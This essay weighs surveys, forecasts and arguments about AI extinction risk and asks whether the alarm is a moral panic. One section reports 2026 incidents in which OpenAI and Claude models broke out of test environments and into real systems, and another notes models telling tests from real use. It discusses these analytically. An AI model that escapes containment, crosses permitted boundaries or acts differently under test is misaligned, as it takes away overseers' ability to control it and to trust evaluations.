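*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Nearly all answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most also answered a question about extinction, assigned at random from a set of three.

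| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

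The median is the middle answer, and the means are higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. A journalist could therefore honestly report 5% or 16% from the same question, and could also say that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes the 14.4% as an "extinction risk", although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

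Some of the medians in the table are hard to reconcile. Respondents gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction in any way, but 10% for extinction through losing control of AI, which is only one of those ways and so cannot be more likely. Adding a limit of 100 years ought to lower an estimate, but it did not change the median. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large and random, so the more likely explanation for the higher figure is that naming a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine. Many respondents probably use 5% and 10% to mean "unlikely but serious".

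Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Wording can also greatly change the public's risk estimates. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates who estimated the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues doubt that specialists would shift as much, partly because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Even so, anyone who reports a survey figure should include the question.

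Only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective", and he thinks this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If people like Dietterich stayed away more often than worried researchers did, the medians are too high. However, 57.8% of respondents to the general question gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who did not take part would have answered zero, about 9% of all those invited (0.15 × 0.578) would still have given 5% or more, a minority too large to call fringe.

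Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers at University College London avoided the framing problem by asking an open question. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, then sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% put existential risk first. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey also found that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, since someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. But they show that a probability researchers gave when asked for one is not enough to support a headline about what they "fear".

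Skill at building AI may not make someone an expert on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any aim gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Some sceptics may therefore doubt the warnings without having considered this argument. But people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about AI safety, so familiarity with its ideas does not prove better judgment.

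These surveys are also old by the standards of the field. Tech Brew notes that the University College London survey dates from summer 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were available. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster. The two questions differ, and a researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs or security, so the newer result is weak evidence of how many expect extinction.

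### What forecasters say

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the predictions of AI specialists with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, including experts on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that they asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period.

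*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Individual answers varied far more than these medians, from about one in a million near the bottom to 37% near the top.

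In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work. The table shows the median probability that AI causes a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction.

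| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is far above all of these. Even in the rapid future, the median expert gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, while Hubinger gave more than twice that for a worse outcome in less than half the time. A headline that presents his figure as the general view of experts is wrong. But a 5% chance that AI kills more than 800 million people would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. The 2026 experts were no more alarmed than those of 2022, though the two groups were made up differently, so comparing them cannot show a trend.

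Some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters probably comes from who joined the 2022 tournament. 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement hear a lot about AI risk. Superforecasters also usually start with how often similar events have happened, and no new technology has ever caused human extinction. Specialists tend to start with a way extinction could happen and ask what would stop it. Past events are a poor guide to a new kind of machine, but a detailed story can seem more probable than it is.

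Discussion does little to close the gap. The institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both had heard the other side's best arguments, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain most of the difference.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, gives no probability of extinction. According to the report, current systems lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of them, but were improving at relevant ones, such as acting independently for longer. It also notes that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. The report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins. The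 latest expert panel and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, also predate them. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said the incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### The argument for danger and the replies to it

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction has four steps, each of which sceptics dispute: AI becomes far more capable than people, it pursues aims its makers did not intend, people lose the ability to stop it, and everyone dies.

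**Capability.** *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea that AI could improve itself at least as far back as the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then build a better successor, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that research also needs computing power, experiments and time, and that greater intelligence doesn't remove those limits. The median respondent in Grace and colleagues' survey thought the explosion argument about as likely to be right as wrong, but saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of matching them. The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also disagreed about whether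 such an explosion is possible.

The accuracy of a warning about the next decade depends heavily on how soon very capable AI arrives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work before 2100. If that happens, the same expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, which makes the overall chance by that date roughly 20%. If extinction requires AI at least that capable, an estimate above 10% by 2036 would mean that such AI, if it arrives, kills everyone more than half the time, and within a few years. Hubinger presumably expects such AI much sooner than the panel does, so much of the disagreement may be about dates. The risk may also depend less on this forecast, because *AI Research Considerations for Human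 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. For example, a system that was extremely good at biology would not need to be good at law to be that dangerous.

**Misaligned aims.** Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A system can score well for reasons they never intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that a very capable system will carry out a request to the letter even when the result is not what people wanted. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Instrumental convergence makes a small error in a system's aims dangerous, because a system with almost any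 aim can achieve more of it with more money and computers and no off switch.

This argument does not depend on software having desires, although many sceptics think it does. A chess program can take your queen without wanting to win. Ball makes a fair complaint about the language in a report that OpenAI commissioned on the Hugging Face breach, which describes AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" running projects, as if they were staff. It is more doubtful whether future systems will seek power in general. Respondents to the 2023 survey considered eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. More than 80% thought it likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals.

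People can keep control of a misbehaving AI system by switching it off, but only if they know it is misbehaving. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that OpenAI's staff could have stopped the models in the July breach at any time if they had been paying attention, as Ball reports. A more capable system might hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. Switching a system off also becomes disruptive once hospitals, banks and armies depend on it. In Hendrycks's story of the executive's inbox, people hand over control gradually because each step is profitable. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano has worked on the problem for years, but he does not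 say here that everyone will die.

**A lethal outcome.** Marcus finds this step missing. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but writes that he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain "with nuance and sophistication" how it would happen. He thinks people who predict extinction underrate human beings and know little about war, even though they envision a war between people and machines.

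One common answer compares superintelligence to a strong chess program. You can be sure the program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make, and if you could predict its moves, you would play as well as it does. By this reasoning, Marcus is asking the weaker player to explain the stronger player's plan. But the comparison is limited, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while people start with all the factories, weapons and power stations. A machine building its own would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting.

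A better answer is that AI could cause extinction without a war. An AI system, or a person using one, might release an engineered disease, which would spread by itself. In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI systems that had already taken permanent control could also deprive people of land, food or energy over many decades. Nobody has published a detailed and convincing plan for either scenario. People who worry about AI say they would not publish such a plan if they had one, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

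Marcus's objection seems to identify a real gap. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters' figures differed by an even larger factor. Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The objection is stronger against a warning of extinction by 2030, the date in Marcus's title, than against a warning about this century, because the slow routes to extinction would take until after 2030.

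A person can estimate the overall risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives capability an 80% chance and each of the three later steps 50% arrives at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone else might agree about capability but give misaligned aims and loss of control 25% each and a lethal outcome 10%, which comes to 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5%. As these invented numbers show, two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still differ twentyfold on the risk of extinction. If they gave only their overall estimates, or p(doom), a reader couldn't tell which steps they disagreed about.

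### What AI systems did in 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 gave both sides concrete events to argue about. Coxon told Wired that he spoke out partly because of events like the July breach of Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test. He also cited the breach when CNN asked him for a scenario that could lead to extinction. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?"

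Mitchell's explanation is much more ordinary. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking because it was testing how well the models could hack, and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place," she said. On this reading, the failure was human, since the software did roughly what people had set it up to do.

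Anthropic first described its own incidents in similar terms. In July it called Claude's first three break-ins operational failures more than alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on alignment. Hall reports that the company said faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible, but the models' biased reasoning and recklessness led them to go ahead. This change deserves some weight because the earlier explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models.

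The incidents are good evidence for some parts of the argument. They show that current models can break into real computer systems without a person directing each step, and that a leading lab can fail to contain a model during a test meant to be safe. They also fit the prediction that a system working towards a goal will cross a boundary if that helps. They do not show that any model had a lasting aim of its own or would have resisted attempts to stop it, and they are not evidence for or against the claim that AI would cause human extinction.

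Mitchell and Hubinger would both have expected something like the breach, so it is little help in deciding between them. If the break-ins stop once companies set up their tests properly, that will support the view that these were security failures. If models keep escaping from well-built tests, or try to hide what they have done, it will be much harder to blame the engineers.

The clearest evidence on capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27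 hours at a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

A doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued for another year, a model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Trends can slow, and success on tasks with checkable answers doesn't guarantee success in the messier parts of research. Still, METR's results make it hard to dismiss the capability step as science fiction, and they suggest that the people who expected slow progress were wrong, though they don't show what a more capable system would aim at.

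### Why the estimates are hard to check

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and a calm one puts it at 0.5%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The worried forecaster then gives humanity about a 98.95% chance of surviving any one year, and the calm forecaster gives it about 99.95%. A year without extinction therefore favours the calm forecaster by a factor of only about 1.01, and a decade without extinction by about 1.11. Someone who began by trusting both equally would need to see about 300 such years before the odds reached 20 to 1 in favour of the calm forecaster.

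Even this is optimistic, because if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, both forecasters expect the years before those systems exist to be quiet, and those years are almost no evidence of which one is right. So humanity's continued survival and calm headlines can't refute Hubinger within his lifetime. For the same reason, he can't point to a record of successful extinction forecasts.

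Forecasts of smaller events can be checked against what happened. The subtitle of Ball's article says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. In one well-known case, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them. Ball also mentions that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, a hope that Ball says leaves drug developers staring into the distance.

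The best answer to Ball is that recent errors about AI's abilities have mostly been underestimates. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how AI would do on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems.

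The 2022 tournament provides the most careful scoring so far, because its participants wrote down probabilities before anyone knew the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The same people had expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all new technology.

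Comparing 8.6% with 2.3% gives a factor of 3.7 in the experts' favour. A quiet decade shifts the odds between the worried and calm forecasters by a factor of only 1.11, so it would take about 130 quiet years to move them as far as this one result did. Forecasts of intermediate events are so useful because they can be checked in time for someone to act on the result.

Forecasters have improved since, but they still tend to underestimate the pace of progress. When the institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the longest software task a model could complete with 80% success was about an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of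 AI Research*, which describes an earlier round of the panel, also found that models had outpaced most near-term forecasts. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do.

People who fear extinction have done reasonably well on these questions. The research group Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from a group of people, three quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The whole group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. This counts against Ball's claim that closeness to the field makes people less reliable, at least for predictions about what AI can do a year ahead.

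It does not show that they are right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. One possible reason, given the multiplication above, is that most of the scored questions were about capability, and a person can be right about capability but badly wrong about aims, control or survival. Several of the tournament's next questions, which come due in 2030, are also about capability. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI as general as human intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

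The public would learn more from forecasts about the other steps. Hubinger and Marcus could each predict how many times in the coming year a model will break out of a properly isolated test, how often one will conceal a forbidden action from its developers, and how long people will take to notice. Outside evaluators could publish the actual figures. If the two men really do disagree about the danger, their forecasting records would differ after two or three years.

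## Whether the alarm is a panic, judged against earlier technology scares

Critics who call the warnings a panic often base their case on history rather than on AI itself. People once feared novels, radio and the population bomb, and those fears now look foolish. Sociologists have studied such episodes for more than fifty years and give the word "panic" a fairly exact meaning.

### What sociologists mean by a moral panic

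Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of how Britain reacted to the mods and rockers, two youth groups who had scuffled at seaside resorts. In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when something comes to look like a threat to a society's values. The media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts propose solutions. Then the alarm fades, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

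In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic. People become anxious about some conduct (concern) and treat those responsible as enemies (hostility). They broadly agree about the threat (consensus), their alarm exceeds the real danger (disproportion), and that alarm starts suddenly and may fade just as fast (volatility).

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that people in a moral panic treat the problem as a symptom of wider moral decline. After a run of fatal shootings in London in 2007, one British politician announced a "collapse of authority" and cited the country's asthma rate and shortage of organ donors. Warnings of extinction from AI mostly concern survival, so they fit this part of the theory badly. Garland separately discusses fears about physical dangers, such as nuclear accidents and global warming, in which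 interest groups argue over science that is hard to settle. AI seems closer to these, though Garland cautions that people who start by worrying about their health often end by condemning someone's way of life.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how new technologies repeatedly raise similar fears. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben finds similar language in recent claims about smartphones. In the cycle Orben describes, the public becomes worried about a technology, and politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

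Orben's examples mostly concern children and their leisure, so her account fits fears about AI companions better than fears about extinction. Radio's critics worried about other people, usually the young, whereas Coxon and Hubinger expect to die along with everyone else if they are right. The cycle explains why worries recur, but it does not show that each one is mistaken. Orben herself warns, in a later announcement from the University of Cambridge, that science is too slow to keep up with digital technology and that "the age of AI" could expose society to further risks.

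### The five criteria applied to AI

Many people are worried about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, protests in India, Britain and France, and local and national governments halting construction of data centres. The protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no single clear meaning, so fear of one system can spread to others that have little in common with it. Much of this concern has nothing to do with extinction, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as a response to the headlines.

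Some people have also become hostile. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The folk devil is harder to identify, since Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is himself among the best-known people warning of extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic is aimed at an imaginary, superhuman version of commercial software, and they call it inverted because the heads of the companies that make the software are raising the alarm. This stretches the theory a long way, because Cohen's folk devils were young people with little power, and the people condemning them were not their leaders.

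People who warn about AI also attract hostility. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, compares "doomers" to doomsday cultists and includes a checklist for spotting them, which lists too much science fiction as one of the signs.

Consensus is the criterion for a moral panic that the alarm over AI meets least well. The White House has questioned the motives behind the September warnings, a Pentagon official has dismissed them, and Marcus has written an essay against them. Lewis had already rejected similar warnings. Garland observes that united public reactions have become rarer since the 1960s, because the targets of an alarm can now find experts and media outlets to defend them. He writes that some recent conflicts began as moral panics and ended as "culture wars", in which the two sides were less unequal in power. The argument over AI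 is much closer to a culture war than to a united public reaction.

The alarm seems volatile, but that is weak evidence of a panic. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), also by Weiss-Blatt, reported that the "AI panic" had peaked and then fallen, and less than two years later Coxon's thread set off a much bigger wave of alarm. Interest in earthquakes also jumps after each one and then fades, while the danger hardly changes.

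### Out of proportion to what?

Many people can be worried, angry and in agreement about a real danger. A panic differs from a sensible reaction only in being out of proportion to the danger, so the charge that the AI headlines are a panic depends on whether they exaggerate the risk.

Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, uses the alarm over LSD in the 1960s to argue that disproportion can be measured. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat to the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the press gave far less attention to the detailed refutation that followed. Goode contrasts this alarm with the mild reaction to alcohol, which can also cause hallucinations and delusions and is proven to harm unborn children.

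Goode also lists signs that an alarm is out of proportion to its cause: horror stories turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, the language becomes overheated and reporters stop checking facts. Some AI coverage shows these signs. The story that an Air Force drone killed its operator was false, and Chen's headline brought Hubinger's deadline forward by about six years. These signs are good evidence of careless reporting, but careless reporters can also exaggerate a real danger. For LSD, Goode could also draw on research into the drug's effects on users, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

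Some critics judge the risk from AI by past deaths. Techdirt quotes Michael Shermer, a well-known sceptic, telling Yudkowsky that lightning, peanut allergies and collisions with deer are all far more likely to kill a person than AI. Past deaths are a good guide to dangers that stay much the same from year to year, but they can understate other dangers. Hydrogen bombs, for example, have killed far fewer people than bee stings, but nobody thinks governments should worry less about them.

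The underlying disagreement is about probability. LeCun puts the risk of extinction at no more than 0.01%, and Hubinger puts it at no less than 10%. In a population of 8 billion, those figures amount to 800,000 and 800 million expected deaths. A reaction that is reasonable for one would be far too strong or far too weak for the other. So a person who calls the alarm a panic has already decided roughly how large the risk is. Luccioni and LaCroix do this when they define a moral panic as outrage far beyond the objective harm and then treat catastrophic risks from AI as hypothetical. They may be right about those risks, but the theory of moral panic cannot show that they are.

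Investigating the danger first makes more sense. Garland recounts how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were also a moral panic. The evidence convinced Jenkins that the problem was real and had been neglected. Garland also notes that Cohen later studied the opposite error, denial, in which people underreact to something terrible. Accusing sceptics of denial therefore requires an estimate of the danger, just as calling the alarm a panic does.

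### Whether earlier false alarms count against this one

In his CSIS essay, Lewis relies instead on the past record, putting AI at the end of a long line of scares and maintaining that every earlier one was mistaken. His strongest example is the fear of overpopulation. People in the early 1970s said the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has more than 8 billion. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Farmers adopted higher-yielding wheat and rice, and famine on that scale never came. Nobody can defend Ehrlich by saying his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said it would happen whatever anyone did.

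Other items on Lewis's list do not support him. He includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only confirmed deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The forecaster probably overstated the toll, but someone who prepared for a pandemic in 2019 would have done much better than someone who dismissed the warning. Lewis also names the "energy crisis" among catastrophes that never occurred, though oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

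Many other warnings were accurate, but people were slow to act on them. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but cigarette sales kept rising for years. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) collect many such cases. The Nature Institute's summary of the 2013 volume mentions tobacco, leaded petrol and mercury in fish.

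Sometimes people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, which can make the warning look silly afterwards. From 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the phase-out avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. In this case, scientists can check whether the phase-out prevented the harm because they understand the chemistry and can measure the gases.

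The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. Programmers had found and fixed many real faults. Because of one they missed, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. However, countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few serious failures, though some of them benefited from repairs that software makers had done elsewhere. The repairs probably prevented a lot of trouble, but the predictions of general collapse would probably have been wrong even without them.

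Neither Lewis's list nor the opposite one shows how often warnings come true, because each author chose the cases after knowing how they had ended. A fair test would collect every serious warning from some period and count how many came true. Even a poor record might not be much comfort, because if nine in ten had been false, the next warning would still start with a 10% chance of being right, which is about the figure Hubinger gave. Lewis is right that frightening stories attract large audiences whether or not they are true. That is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence when someone offers it.

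### The European study of 88 alleged false alarms

One study started with a list of supposed false alarms and checked them. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none they could use. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner took up the question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 report. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases, most of them from a handful of authors who thought governments regulated too much.

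Hansen and Tickner then compared each case with reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, if there were none, the scientific literature. They counted a case as a "false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Class | Cases | Example | Reason for the class |
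|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools | Evidence showed that the danger existed |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | The evidence was uncertain or disputed |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator acted on the alarm |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics considered one danger and ignored others |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Removing one danger could create another |
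| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 | Regulators acted and the danger was not real |

The 28 real risks include damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke, so people had confidently dismissed some of the most important warnings of the century as false alarms.

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus that had killed tens of millions, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner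 think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but they fault how officials handled disagreement. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The study found 4 false alarms among 88 cases, but critics had picked out those cases, so the result mostly shows how unreliable the critics were, not how often alarms are false. The study's definition of a false alarm also leaves out alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation. The MMR scare was false and persuaded some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. A judgment about headlines should include such cases. Even if all 11 unregulated alarms among the 88 had been false, the total would be 15, or 17%. At least one of them was justified,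 since the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women.

The large undecided group matters more, because Hansen and Tickner require strong evidence of safety before they call an alarm false. Such evidence is hard to get, so an alarm about a harmless product could stay undecided for decades. They favour precaution and acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. But their count would have to change a great deal to support Lewis's claim that such alarms always prove wrong.

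By their rules, the alarm about extinction from AI belongs among the undecided cases, alongside some that will probably turn out to be harmless. Most of the 88 cases concerned chemicals, foods or medicines, which researchers could test on animals or study in people who had already been exposed. They could also learn from the first victims in time to protect others. In 1976 officials knew by the end of the winter that they had been wrong about the flu. The false positives did fairly little harm, partly because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners when the United States put warning labels on saccharin. Failing to halt AI could lead to human extinction if the danger is real, but halting it for decades over an imaginary danger could do far more harm than those false positives did.

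## Whether the warnings serve AI companies commercially

A warning that AI could kill everyone might make money for the company that gives it. It could advertise the product's power to investors and customers, lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or make a model the company holds back look more valuable. A company could gain in one of these ways while losing in another, so each possible benefit needs its own evidence, although critics often call all of this hype.

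### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a company's boasts. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's chief executive keeps telling investors that the company is developing technology astonishingly good at making people buy things. Someone who warns the public about Meta's "mind-control ray" repeats that claim, and investors may hear it as good news.

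Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the idea to AI. Vinsel was complaining that critics were gullible. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay by Jones (2026) for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses Vinsel's word for the companies' own warnings and calls them "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". This is a more serious charge because it accuses executives of advertising.

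Serazio suggests that the warnings might work as advertising because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. A customer may then assume that software capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine work such as email. Tech Policy Lab reports that Emily Bender, in a BBC article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", described the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Cade Diehm of the World Ethical Data Foundation wrote in Raconteur that every new scare adds another zero to someone's valuation, but he gave no valuations from before and after a scare.

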